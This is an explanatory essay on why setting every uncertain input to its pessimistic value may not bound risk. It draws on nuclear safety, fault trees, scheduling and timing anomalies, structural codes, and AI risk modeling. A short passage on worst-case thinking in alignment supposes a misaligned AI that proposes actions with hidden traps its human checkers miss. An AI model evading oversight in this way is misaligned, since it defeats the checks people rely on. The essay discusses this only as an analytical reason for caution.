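# When worst-case inputs do not give a worst-case estimate of AI risk

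## What a worst-case choice of inputs is meant to guarantee

Risk analysts often have to estimate how much harm a technology could do before anyone has measured the quantities that the estimate depends on. A common method is to assign a pessimistic value to every uncertain quantity and treat the result as an upper limit on the true risk. Engineers have long used this method for nuclear plants, regulators have used it for toxic chemicals, and it now appears in arguments about advanced AI. Whether the result is an upper limit depends on the model that uses those values.

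A *risk model* is a rule that turns inputs, such as failure rates and numbers of attempts, into an estimate of harm. Each uncertain input is a *parameter*. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply three things: how often a harmful chain of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm that follows. A toy version for cyber attacks, with invented numbers, looks like this:

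| | Best guess | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 10% |
| Harm per success | 1 million dollars | 5 million dollars |
| Expected harm per year (the product) | 400,000 dollars | 50 million dollars |

A *pessimistic value* is the end of a parameter's plausible range that the analyst believes raises the estimated risk. Engineers call such a value "conservative". Each pessimistic value in the table is five times the best guess, so the product is 125 times higher. An analyst who offers 50 million dollars as a ceiling is making a *bounding argument*, which claims that the risk is no higher than a stated figure without estimating the risk itself. This is appealing because nobody has to agree on the best guesses, and a regulator who finds 50 million dollars a year acceptable needs no further analysis.

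"Conservative" can also mean something weaker. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a Safety Directors Forum guide for the UK nuclear industry, calls an approach conservative if its result should lie on the safe side of the best estimate. For example, a calculated radiation dose of 60 millisieverts is conservative if the best estimate is 15. This compares the result only with the best estimate, which may itself be too low. In the same guide, "worst case" implies that no credible case is worse. An analyst can easily show that a result is conservative in the weaker sense and then wrongly treat it as a worst case.

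In AI governance, this reasoning matters for safety cases and capability thresholds. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear operators write them for their plants, and according to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include them in their safety frameworks. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer commits to stronger safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe this commitment as "if-then", meaning that if a test result reaches the threshold, the developer applies a set of protective measures.

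### Why analysts choose pessimistic values

The oldest reason for choosing worst-case inputs is to compensate for limited knowledge. According to *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2019 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, early reactor safety analysts set both the plant conditions and the physical models to unfavourable values because they understood the physics imperfectly and wanted large margins. Better experiments and computer codes have since made this fully pessimistic approach rare, and the agency now suggests it only where knowledge and experimental support are limited. AI fits that description fairly well, since there is still little data on real harms that anyone can link directly to AI systems.

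A worst-case choice of inputs can also save work. An operator with several sealed radioactive sources can treat each one as if it were the strongest and write a single analysis for all of them. The Safety Directors Forum recommends this, provided that it does not impose onerous rules on the weaker sources.

Worst-case inputs are also meant to make any error fall on the safe side. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix that one member of a US expert committee wrote in defence of cautious estimates of pollution risk, compares the analyst to a traveller catching a plane. If she hears that the queue at the ticket desk may take no time or twenty minutes, she does not plan for the average of ten, because arriving ten minutes late would be far worse than arriving ten minutes early. An analyst who reasons this way would rather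 overestimate a risk than underestimate it, but the appendix is explicit that both errors remain possible. The analyst can therefore prefer the cautious figure without believing that it is an upper limit on the risk.

Worst-case thinking is also common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, noticed that people in the field defend it for several distinct reasons and often conflate them, as he had himself. One reason is that there may be an opponent. If a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever humans check them for hidden traps, the AI will look for a trap that the humans miss, so the check can fail even if most possible actions are harmless. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) bases its case for worst-case analysis on the same point, that a system with the wrong objectives seeks out edge cases.

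Another reason, easily confused with that one, is that bad options may be common. If most of the models that a training process could produce are misaligned, it will probably produce a misaligned one. But the process isn't selecting for bad models, and if half of the possible models were fine, the odds would be even. Shlegeris also argues from where effort helps most. If the odds of success follow an S-shaped curve as research progresses, extra work improves them most when they are near even, so an optimist should prepare for worlds that are worse than expected and a pessimist for worlds that are better. He adds that a plan may need a hundred things to go right, each likely on its own, and that people are generally too optimistic about their plans.

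His remaining reason comes from cryptography. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper who reads every message, although most messages have no such reader, because a scheme that is secure against this eavesdropper is also secure against a weaker one. Of his reasons, this is the closest to the risk analyst's inference. It extends a result from the hardest case to every easier one, which works because the cases can be ordered by difficulty. The argument about effort, by contrast, does not establish any upper limit.

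### The premises

In the toy model, the worst-case inputs do give the worst-case estimate. The estimate is the product of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, so raising any of these never lowers it. Starting from any combination of values within the three ranges, raising the attempts to 100, the chance of success to 10% and the harm to 5 million dollars brings the estimate to 50 million dollars. No combination within the ranges can therefore give more than that.

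The proof works because the model is *monotone*, meaning that raising a parameter never lowers the risk, whatever the other parameters are. (If low values are the dangerous ones, as with the strength of a lock, then lowering the parameter never lowers the risk.) In a monotone model, setting every parameter to its pessimistic value gives the *joint worst case*, the combination of parameter values with the highest risk.

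Real risk models are more complicated than a product of three numbers. An analyst needs six premises to conclude that an upper bound on a model's estimate is also an upper bound on harm in the world.

1. *The analyst knows the harmful direction of each parameter.* More attacks mean more harm, clearly enough. Inside a reactor the direction can be much harder to see, as analysts found with coolant pumps, and the IAEA warns of a high risk that values picked by engineering judgement will not give conservative results. The value also has to go far enough in the right direction. The Safety Directors Forum tells of a safety case author who knew of two fires in a facility in ten years, argued that the operators had since fixed the causes, and entered a fire frequency of one in 10,000 years.

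2. *That direction does not change with the other parameters.* An *interaction* exists when the effect of one parameter on risk depends on the value of another. The toy model already contains a harmless one, since an extra attempt matters more when attempts usually succeed. Trouble starts when an interaction is strong enough to turn the effect around. Testing the inputs one at a time may not reveal this, and the IAEA cautions that such tests can mislead for just that reason. It also notes that several deliberate conservatisms can cancel out, and that an assumption may be conservative at the start of an accident and stop being so later on.

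3. *The calculation covers dependence between failures.* *Dependence* is the tendency of two failures to occur together more or less often than chance would have it. Suppose each of two safeguards fails at most once in 100 demands. Multiplying gives a joint failure once in 10,000. If a single power cut disables both, the true figure can be once in 100, although neither safeguard has done worse than its pessimistic value.

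4. *Assuming more uncertainty never lowers the result.* Widening a range to be on the safe side usually looks like pure caution. But some models take in a whole probability distribution, and a wider distribution can carry probability away from the dangerous outcomes as well as towards them. The name for a fall in a calculated probability that comes from assuming more uncertainty is *dilution*.

5. *One set of inputs is worst for every measure of risk.* The IAEA denies that this holds in general and wants analysts to choose conservative values separately for each safety criterion. An example in the UK guide shows why. Designers of a tank for self-heating radioactive liquor gave it four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquor, and apparently gave little thought to over-cooling. In operation the tank over-cooled, and the operators shut two coils down. The highest heat load was the worst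 input for one problem and the best for the other.

6. *The model counts all the hazards.* That means both *removed hazards*, the accidents a new system prevents, and *added hazards*, the accidents that happen only because it exists, since a precaution can bring dangers of its own. A bad value for a listed hazard does nothing about an unlisted one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some routes to a successful attack, and for simplicity they leave out the "leak" term with which modellers normally allow for such routes.

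### The complaint that the method overestimates

Most critics of pessimistic inputs worry that they overstate risk. The Safety Directors Forum regards too much caution as a more common fault than too little in UK nuclear safety cases. Its main example is the dose to a worker after an airborne release, which depends on how much radioactive material was present, what fraction escaped and how much of that the filters removed. If each of these is set ten times worse than its best estimate, the errors multiply and the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high.

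The guide also gives examples from practice. One operator routinely calculated worst-case and best-estimate internal doses, which differed by a factor of about 200. Reviewers found that the "best estimate" already included so many cautious assumptions that they judged it suitably conservative as it stood. At another site, engineers fitted an interlock to keep people away from fuel on a ramp. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trip the interlock.

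Percentiles make the complaint exact. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, uses that name for what happens when an analyst combines upper-bound values of several inputs: the result sits at a higher percentile of risk than any of the inputs did. Take three independent inputs, multiplied together, each lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let the three curves have the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of each input, the value it exceeds with a probability of only 5%, lies 1.645σ above the middle of its curve. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the calculated risk lies 3 × 1.645σ above the middle of the curve for the product. That curve, however, has a standard deviation of only √3 × σ, because independent errors partly offset one another. Dividing gives

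3 × 1.645 / √3 = √3 × 1.645 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations,

which is about the 99.8th percentile. The analyst meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of being too low and has accepted about 1 in 450. With ten inputs the chance is around one in ten million.

The size of the overshoot depends on how uncertain the inputs are. Suppose each of the three inputs has a 95th percentile ten times its median, which fits the UK example if "best estimate" means the median. The calculated dose is then 1,000 times the median dose, while the true 95th percentile of the dose is only about 54 times the median. The calculated dose is therefore roughly 18 times the true 95th percentile. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) applied this ratio, among other measures, to simulations from the literature and found that the effect was dramatic in some cases and modest in others.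 *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses* (Jamali, 2015) adds that estimates often become extremely conservative sooner than experts intuitively expect. The UK guide's remedy is to use roughly 95th-percentile values for two parameters and means for the rest. In the three-input example, this still gives a dose near the 99th percentile, though the overshoot is much smaller.

Overestimates do harm besides wasting money. *Perils of Prudence* argues that they distort regulators' choice of which risks to control, so that society may end up with more risk overall. Adam Finkel, a risk analyst who in 1989 defended prudent estimates against their critics, concedes much of this. If an analyst assumes that someone lives at the fence of every chemical plant, always downwind, the estimate may be nearly right for one plant and far too high for another where nobody lives nearby, so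 that the two estimates rank the plants wrongly.

Finkel's defence is that a figure can be very likely to exceed the truth without being extravagant. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five exceeded that level because a few very bad homes pulled the average up. The National Academies appendix adds that if the standard error of a lognormal quantity is a factor of 25 in either direction, its mean and 95th percentile are nearly equal. If the uncertainty is wider still, multiplying 95th percentiles gives a result *below* the mean risk, and each further input increases the shortfall. Uncertainty that wide is a lot to assume for every input, so the complaint still holds in ordinary cases, though it is weakest where the least is known.

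The 99.8th percentile also depends on two conditions that Bogen states: the inputs are independent, and risk increases with each of them. Neither is safe to assume. Murray and colleagues point out that more attackers may try when attacks are more likely to succeed, a link their model leaves out. If the logarithms of the three inputs have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the calculated figure falls to about the 98th percentile, and if they are perfectly correlated, it falls to exactly the 95th.

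A mistake about the direction of an input's effect is more serious. Suppose one of the three inputs actually lowers the risk, so the model should divide by it, but the analyst still sets it to its 95th percentile. The supposedly conservative figure is then at about the 83rd percentile. With two such mistakes, it is at about the 17th, well below the median.

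## When the harmful direction of a parameter depends on the others

The proof for the toy cyber-attack model extends to any monotone model, however many parameters it has. Write the risk as R(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), and let b₁, b₂, …, bₙ be the harmful ends of the ranges. From any starting combination, moving the parameters to these ends one at a time never lowers the risk, so

R(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ≤ R(b₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ≤ … ≤ R(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ).

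The proof requires very little else, so the model can be nonlinear or discontinuous. The parameters can also be correlated, because correlations change only how likely each combination is, and the inequality holds for every combination. But every step requires b₁ to be the harmful end whatever values the other parameters take, and that condition fails in the cases below.

### Unexpected corners and interior maxima

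Suppose a model is linear in each parameter separately but not monotone. When the other parameters are fixed, risk is a straight-line function of the remaining one, so it is highest at one end of that parameter's range (or constant throughout). From any starting point, the analyst can therefore move each parameter in turn to an end of its range without lowering the risk. This leads to a corner, where every parameter is at one end or the other, so the maximum risk occurs at some corner. It may not be the corner the analyst expected, because which end of one parameter's range gives the higher risk can depend on the values of the others. The number of corners also grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten parameters to more than a million for twenty.

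Two drivers approaching each other on a wide road make a simple case. Both normally keep to the right. If one of them switches to the left they collide, and if both switch they pass safely. Let x and y be the chances that each driver switches, independently of the other. Harm occurs when exactly one of them acts, so

R = x(1 − y) + y(1 − x) = x + y − 2xy.

The risk is 1 at (1, 0), where one driver always switches and the other never does, but 0 at (1, 1), the supposedly pessimistic corner.

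An analyst could miss this when the numbers are less extreme. Suppose the best guess for each driver is 0.3 and the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.9. The best-guess risk is 0.42. Raising either x or y alone to 0.9 increases the risk to 0.66, so an analyst who tests one driver at a time could conclude that higher values are worse. But raising both to 0.9 reduces the risk to 0.18, less than half the best guess. The maximum is 0.82, with one driver at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The effect reverses because each unit of x adds 1 − 2y to the risk, which is positive when y is below one half and negative when y is above it.

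When a model is not linear in each parameter, even checking all the corners may not be enough. If both drivers switch with the same unknown chance x, the risk becomes 2x(1 − x). Doubling this to scale it from 0 to 1 gives R = 4x(1 − x), which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1 but 1 at x = 1/2. An analyst who checked only the two ends of the range would conclude that there was no risk. Fuel vapour in a closed tank behaves roughly this way, because it cannot ignite when there is too little fuel or too little air.

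### Fault trees with and without NOT

Reliability engineers encountered the same distinction in fault trees. A fault tree starts from a system failure and works back to the component failures that could cause it, joining them with logic gates. An AND gate's output occurs if all its inputs occur, an OR gate's if at least one does, and a NOT gate's if its input does not. Beeson and Andrews (2003), in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis*, call a tree *coherent* if every component matters in some situation and a component's failure never turns a failed system into a working one. Any tree built only from AND and OR gates meets the second condition, so a component's failure never makes the system safer. A tree with a NOT gate may be *non-coherent*, meaning a working component can contribute to the system's failure.

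In a hypothetical plant, gas explodes if a pipe leaks while the electricity is on, because live equipment supplies the spark. The fault tree for the explosion therefore combines "pipe leaks" with "power has *not* failed". An analyst who cautiously assumes that the power supply is unreliable lowers the calculated chance of an explosion.

If components fail independently, the system's failure probability is linear in each component's failure probability, so the worst case lies at a corner. For a coherent tree, this is the corner where every component is least reliable. To study non-coherent trees, Beeson and Andrews calculate two quantities for each component: the probability that the rest of the system is in a state where the component's failure would bring the system down, and the probability that it is in a state where the component's repair would do so. They add the two to rank components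 by importance. Subtracting the second from the first instead gives a difference whose sign shows the harmful direction. In the drivers example, with "switches" in place of "fails", the two quantities for the first driver are 1 − y and y, and their difference is the 1 − 2y found above.

The problem does not arise in most fault trees, because engineers leave out NOT gates. Andrews (2008), in *The use of not logic in fault tree analysis*, reports that engineers are generally discouraged from using them because they can make a tree non-coherent. According to Sharvia and Papadopoulos, in *Non-coherent modelling in compositional fault tree analysis*, academics still dispute whether NOT gates are useful, and the standard *Fault Tree Handbook* does not include them. A monotone fault tree is therefore weak evidence that the plant is monotone, since leaving out NOT gates would make the tree monotone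 either way.

The convention is often harmless. If the gas plant analyst keeps the leak but drops the condition about the power, they get the probability of a leak, which is at least as high as the probability of an explosion. The danger is that an analyst will drop a whole route to an accident because it involves a component that works as intended.

### Shorter tasks that finish later

*Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) describes a scheduling system that contains no NOT gate or anything that looks like one. Identical processors share a list of tasks, some of which have to wait for others to finish. Whenever a processor is free, it takes the first task on the list that no processor has started and that has nothing left to wait for. If there is no such task, it stays idle until another processor finishes one. Once a processor starts a task, it works on it without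 interruption.

*Scheduling Anomalies*, a set of Harvey Mudd College lecture slides on Graham's work, gives an example with nine tasks and three processors. In list order, the tasks take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 units of time. Task 9 must wait for task 1, and tasks 5 to 8 must wait for task 4.

At time 0 the processors take tasks 1, 2 and 3. Tasks 2 and 3 end at time 2. One of the free processors takes task 4, and the other idles because no other task is ready. At time 3 task 1 ends, and its processor scans the list. Tasks 5 to 8 are still waiting for task 4, so it takes task 9, the longest, which will run until time 12. Task 4 ends at time 4, and the other two processors run tasks 5 and 6, then 7 and 8, and also finish at time 12.

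Now make every task one unit shorter. Task 1 ends at time 2, and so does task 4, which ran from 1 to 2. All three processors are then free, and tasks 5, 6 and 7 are ready and stand above task 9 in the list, so they go first. Task 9 cannot start until time 5 and ends at 13. If task 4 alone is one unit shorter, the delay is worse:

| | Full lengths | Every task 1 unit shorter | Only task 4 is 1 unit shorter |
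|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 ends | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Task 4 ends | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Task 9 starts | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Everything is finished | 12 | 13 | 16 |

The schedule finishes at 12 when every task takes its longest possible time, but it can finish later when all nine tasks run faster, so an engineer who promised 12 as a safe deadline could miss it. The finish time depends on whether task 1 ends before task 4, because the long task then gets a processor while the tasks competing with it are still waiting. Changes that seem purely helpful can also upset this order. Adding a fourth processor raises the finish time from 12 to 15, and letting tasks 5 and 6 start without waiting for task 4 raises it to 16.

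In this example, the worst value can even fall between the ends of a parameter's range. If the other tasks stay at full length and task 4 can take anywhere from half a unit to two units, the finish time is 15.5 at half a unit, 16 at one unit and 12 at two units. Testing only the two ends would miss the worst value.

Graham also proved that shortening the tasks, loosening the waiting rules or reordering the list can multiply the finish time by at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′, where n is the number of processors before the change and n′ the number after it. With three processors throughout, the factor is 5/3. For the nine tasks, 20 is therefore a valid upper bound on the finish time, but the 12 that came from the longest task times is not. Graham built other examples that come arbitrarily close to the general limit, so no smaller factor would be safe in general.

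### Timing anomalies in safety-critical computers

A computer that controls a car or an aircraft must respond in time, so engineers calculate the *worst-case execution time* of its programs, the longest time each could take on a given processor. Much of the uncertainty comes from the cache, a small, fast memory. If the cache holds the data an instruction needs (a hit), the instruction runs quickly. If not (a miss), the processor must fetch the data from slower memory. Analysts used to assume a miss wherever they were unsure. Lundqvist and Stenström (1999) showed in *Timing anomalies in dynamically scheduled microprocessors* that this assumption can underestimate the worst-case time, because a program sometimes finishes sooner after a miss than after a hit.

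*A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies* explains two ways in which a faster step can make a whole program slower. The first is Graham's effect at the scale of single instructions. An instruction that finishes early lets a less important one occupy a unit that a more important one is about to need. The second involves branch prediction, in which a processor guesses which way a program will go and fetches instructions in advance. If the guess is wrong, these fetches push useful data out of the cache. When the first fetch misses the cache, it takes so long that the processor detects the wrong guess before it pushes out more data. When the first fetch hits, the processor has time to make more of these harmful fetches.

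Researchers at first believed that processors that handle instructions strictly in order were immune to anomalies. Lundqvist later corrected this in his own thesis. Reineke and colleagues describe a fairly simple in-order processor, the Motorola ColdFire 5307, whose method of replacing cache contents causes anomalies.

The effect also appears in whole control systems. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three repeating tasks, two of which form a chain from sensor to response. When every task takes its longest time, the slowest reaction to an outside event takes 8 units. If the third task, which is outside the chain, finishes early once, the slowest reaction takes 12. The early finish lets the responding task run before the new data has arrived, so the data isn't used until that task runs again.

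More pessimistic assumptions do not necessarily produce a worst-case estimate. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which seven tasks run on a mixture of faster and slower processors. With every task at its longest time, the simulated response takes 18 units. Treating every processor as the slowest of its kind raises the estimate to 20. But a run in which some tasks were shorter than their maximum took 20.5, so even the more cautious estimate was too low. An engineer who saw the estimate rise from 18 to 20 might well have thought the added margin was enough.

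The same paper gives some idea of how common the problem is. It reports tests on thousands of random systems, each run 10,000 times with random task times. Under one scheduling rule, at least one run exceeded the all-longest simulation in 44.8% of systems with 20 tasks and few dependencies between them. The share was 0.3% or less where most tasks depended on one another, and under another rule it never rose above 2.6%. These figures are minimums, since 10,000 random runs can miss a rare combination of task times.

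### Weight that pulls down and holds down

Structural design codes have rules for parameters whose harmful direction can change. A heavier roof is more likely to collapse under snow but less likely to lift off in a gale, so whether a high or a low self-weight is the pessimistic value depends on another parameter, the wind. The European standard for structural design therefore distinguishes *unfavourable* loads, which push a structure towards the failure under study, from *favourable* ones, which resist it. In the edition published in Britain as BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), designers must use two values for self-weight, at the 5th and 95th percentiles, if the structure is very sensitive to it, even if the weight varies little.

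Whether extra weight in a beam is harmful can depend on where it is. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, a presentation by the chair of the committee responsible for the standard, analyses a beam that spans 5 metres between supports A and B and extends about 3.5 metres beyond B. The overhang may carry people or goods. If it tips down, the end at A lifts. The weight of the span between the supports holds A down, while the weight of the overhang helps to lift it.

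The code covers uncertainty by multiplying each load by a factor. An unfavourable self-weight gets 1.35 and an unfavourable variable load gets 1.5. For the weight that holds a structure down, the new rule uses 1.15. Let x be the variable load per metre divided by the beam's own weight per metre. Taking moments about B, the end at A stays down as long as

1.15 − 0.5 × 1.35 − 0.5 × 1.5x > 0,

which means that x must be below about 0.63. A designer who reasoned that heavier is always worse would put 1.35 on both parts of the beam. The first term then becomes 1.35, and the beam appears safe up to x = 0.9. For a load three-quarters of the beam's own weight, the "heavier" calculation finds that A needs no anchor and the code's calculation finds that it does.

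How far to push the favourable value is a separate judgement. The older rule used 0.9 for the weight that holds the beam down and 1.1 for the weight that lifts it, which lowers the limit from 0.63 to 0.47. Formichi notes that these older factors did not follow the calibration methods used for other kinds of failure. He also acknowledges that a factor above 1 on a *helpful* weight may look counter-intuitive. It makes more sense given that both parts of the beam usually come from the same material, so if one is heavier than expected, the other probably is too.

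Using one factor for all self-weight can mislead about strength as well as balance. In another of Formichi's examples, the overhang's weight reduces the bending in the middle of the span. Multiplying both weights by 1.35 gives a bending moment there about 40% lower than multiplying only the span's weight.

### How often models are monotone, and how to check

Many real risk models are monotone. These include sums and products of non-negative quantities, AND/OR fault trees, and models that feed the result of one of these into another. They cover much of ordinary risk analysis, including the product of attempts, success rate and harm that Murray and colleagues use for AI.

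Even if a parameter's harmful direction can reverse, it may not do so within the ranges that matter. The risk from the two drivers rises with both x and y when both are below one half, and most component failure probabilities are far below that. But an analyst with little data may need a range from 0.1 to 0.9, and such a wide range is more likely to include the point where the direction changes.

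The easiest check is to read the model for features that may make the harmful direction of one parameter depend on the others. These include subtractions, NOT gates, "exactly one" conditions, priority rules, shared resources, and any step where one event changes the order of others. Such reordering misled people about both Graham's processors and the cache.

If a model is linear in each parameter, the analyst can determine whether it is monotone by calculating the risk at every corner. The model is monotone over the whole range if raising any single parameter from its low end to its high end never lowers the risk, whichever corner the move starts from. Checking the corners is enough because the slope in one parameter is linear in each of the others, so its lowest value is also at a corner. The drivers' case, with ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, has only four corners and fails the check because, with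 y at 0.9, raising x from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the risk from 0.82 to 0.18.

With more complicated models, the analyst can vary all the parameters together at random and look for any result above the supposed ceiling. In a ten-task system, Zhu and colleagues found a run of 139 units this way, compared with 119 from the all-longest simulation and 129 from the more cautious version. One such run refutes the ceiling, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the ceiling holds. Directed searches do better than random ones, which can easily miss the worst case. If the worst case has each of twenty parameters at one end of its range, a uniform random draw has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of putting every parameter in the tenth of its range nearest that end.

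Engineers can sometimes change the system to make it monotone instead. For the ten-task system, the same researchers fixed the order in which tasks start and the type of processor each may use. They proved that shorter tasks could then never delay the finish, so 119 became a true maximum. These restrictions made the average response 4.2% slower across all the random systems they tested. Similarly, the designers of the SIC processor made it access memory in program order and switched off branch prediction. *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines* (Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues, 2025) proves that a faster memory access on SIC cannot cause a slower run, at least when two runs differ in only one such access.

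Someone estimating what attackers or drivers will do cannot redesign them, but can replace the model with a monotone one whose output is never lower than the original's. For the drivers, the chance that at least one switches is x + y − xy, which rises with both x and y and is never less than the chance that exactly one switches. Setting both to 0.9 gives 0.99. No combination within the ranges can exceed this bound, though it is well above the true maximum of 0.82.

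## A reactor accident that the pessimistic assumption hid

In 1979, American reactor engineers discovered that one of their standard worst-case assumptions was not the worst case. Safety analysts routinely assumed that the large pumps that circulate water through a reactor would stop at the start of an accident, since losing equipment is normally bad. But in some accidents, it was more dangerous for the pumps to run for a while and then stop.

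The plants were pressurised-water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. A *loss-of-coolant accident* occurs if a pipe breaks and this water escapes. The nuclear reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so emergency pumps must inject enough water to keep it covered. Under US rules, the plant's owner must show by calculation that the *cladding*, the metal tubing around the fuel, would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Appendix K of the rules prescribes pessimistic inputs for this calculation.

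### An assumption borrowed from large breaks

Analysts also assumed that the plant lost its outside electricity supply when the pipe broke. The coolant pumps then stop at once, and the emergency pumps have to wait for diesel generators to start. For most large breaks, losing power is worse than keeping it, because the system empties so quickly that a few seconds' delay in starting the emergency pumps matters. Losing the flow that the coolant pumps drive through the core also matters.

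Small breaks develop over minutes or hours. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined them in NUREG-0623, a November 1979 report on stopping the coolant pumps late in such accidents. They found that analysts had applied the loss-of-power assumption for large breaks to small ones "without the benefit of supporting analyses".

In a small break, a working coolant pump can contribute to an accident. Analysts had treated the pump, in fault-tree terms, as a component that can contribute only by failing. The mistake was easy to make because the pumps cool the core, so assuming they were not running seemed purely cautious.

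### Why a late stop is worse than an early one

When a small break opens, the pressure falls and some of the remaining water boils. If the main coolant pumps have stopped, the liquid settles in the lower parts of the system, including the reactor vessel, and steam collects above it. Once the liquid has dropped below the level of the hole, mostly steam escapes. Steam is far less dense than water, so the system loses much less mass each second and the emergency pumps have a better chance of keeping up.

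Running pumps prevent this separation. They churn the steam and water into a froth and drive it around the loops, past the hole, so liquid keeps pouring out. The system therefore ends up with less water than if the pumps had stopped early. The shortage does little harm while the pumps run, because even a thin froth cools the fuel if it moves through the core fast enough.

The core is in danger if the pumps stop after much of the water has gone. The froth then collapses, and the remaining liquid falls to the bottom of the vessel. If there is too little to cover the core, the upper part of the fuel is surrounded by steam and heats up until the emergency pumps refill the vessel.

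If the pumps stop later still, the pressure may have fallen far enough for tanks of water under gas pressure to empty into the system and for high-volume, low-pressure pumps to start delivering water. A collapse at that point leaves the core uncovered only briefly.

Babcock & Wilcox, one of the three manufacturers of these reactors in the United States, analyzed this sequence for a range of break sizes in its *Supplemental Small Break Analysis*. One break is 0.2 square feet, the area of a round hole about 6 inches across. If the pumps stop while steam fills 60% of the system or less, enough water remains to keep the core covered. If they stop at 180 seconds, when steam fills 73%, the core is uncovered for about 450 seconds. If they stop at 400 seconds, when steam fills 98%, the core is uncovered for only about 60 seconds, because the tanks and low-pressure pumps start adding water almost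 immediately.

The company estimated that uncovered cladding would heat by about 6.5°F per second if nothing cooled it. At that rate, 60 seconds adds about 390°F and 450 seconds adds more than 2,900°F, enough to far exceed the limit from any starting temperature. But steam would provide some cooling, and the engineers suspected that even the 450-second case might be acceptable once they allowed for it.

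The dangerous delay depends on the size of the hole:

| Area of the break (square feet) | Diameter of an equivalent round hole | Delays in stopping the pumps that could break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.4 inches | none |
| 0.2 | 6.1 inches | 180 to 400 seconds |
| 0.1 | 4.3 inches | 250 to 2,350 seconds |
| 0.075 | 3.7 inches | 300 to 3,000 seconds |
| 0.05 | 3.0 inches | 450 to 4,350 seconds |
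| 0.025 | 2.1 inches | 2,500 to 8,000 seconds |

These windows are cautious estimates. Babcock & Wilcox thought the 0.2 and 0.025 square foot breaks might have no dangerous delay, even with the inputs Appendix K prescribes. NUREG-0623 gives the company's critical region as roughly 0.025 to 0.25 square feet, with delays of 2 minutes to 2 hours. Westinghouse, another manufacturer, put the critical delay at 600 seconds for a 3-inch break in its own design.

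The pessimistic choice of delay in stopping the pumps depends on the size of the break. Stopping them after 300 seconds is dangerous with a hole of 0.2 square feet and harmless with one of 0.05, while after 1,000 seconds the reverse is true. Testing only the two extremes would not have exposed the problem either. Babcock & Wilcox and Westinghouse both found that the core stayed cool enough if the pumps stopped at once or never stopped, so the most dangerous delays lay between those extremes. Calculations by Combustion Engineering, the third manufacturer, did not show that leaving the pumps running was acceptable in its own plants.

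### The instructions that changed in July

The NRC looked into the pumps because of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a reactor lost water through a valve that had stuck open. According to a staff paper that Stello (1982) circulated in *CRGR Meeting Number 20*, the agenda of an NRC review committee, the core stayed cool while the coolant pumps ran and was seriously damaged after the operators stopped them. The NRC therefore concluded that the pumps should stay on.

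On 5 April 1979 it told plants of the Babcock & Wilcox design that if the high-pressure emergency pumps started while the coolant pumps were running, operators should keep at least one coolant pump running in each loop. It sent similar instructions to Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants on 14 April. In June the staff asked for further analysis of small breaks, including the effect of the coolant pumps. Babcock & Wilcox reported early in July that running the pumps and then losing them could uncover the core, but stopping them within about three minutes would not. Calculations for the other two designs also showed unacceptable heating if the pumps stopped late.

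On 26 July the NRC reversed its instructions and told operators to stop every coolant pump as soon as the reactor had shut down and low pressure had started the emergency injection.

The April instruction fitted what had happened at Three Mile Island, where running pumps had cooled the core and stopping them had preceded the damage. But nobody could tell from one accident what would have happened if the operators had stopped the pumps in the first few minutes. The instruction also depended on the pumps continuing to run, which nobody could guarantee. They might lose power or seize. According to Stello's paper, Combustion Engineering thought that running the pumps throughout the accident would probably damage them, citing their bearings, seals, vibration and cooling water. An operator who followed the instruction could therefore have brought the plant to the point where a pump failure would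 do the most harm.

### How far the other margins covered the mistake

NRC staff had more confidence in the qualitative finding than in the exact temperatures and times. The calculations also used pessimistic inputs, so a result above 2,200°F did not mean a real core would get that hot.

Babcock & Wilcox tested this on a case it expected to be close to the worst, in which the break was 0.05 square feet and the pumps stopped when steam filled 90% of the system. It made three inputs more realistic. It used the standard estimate of decay heat instead of 1.2 times that. It assumed that both trains of emergency pumps worked, not just one. And it replaced a power distribution concentrated near the top of the core, where fuel is uncovered first, with a distribution representative of normal operation. With these inputs, the core was uncovered for about 375 seconds, compared with a maximum of around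 600 seconds in the earlier calculations, and the cladding stayed below 1,900°F.

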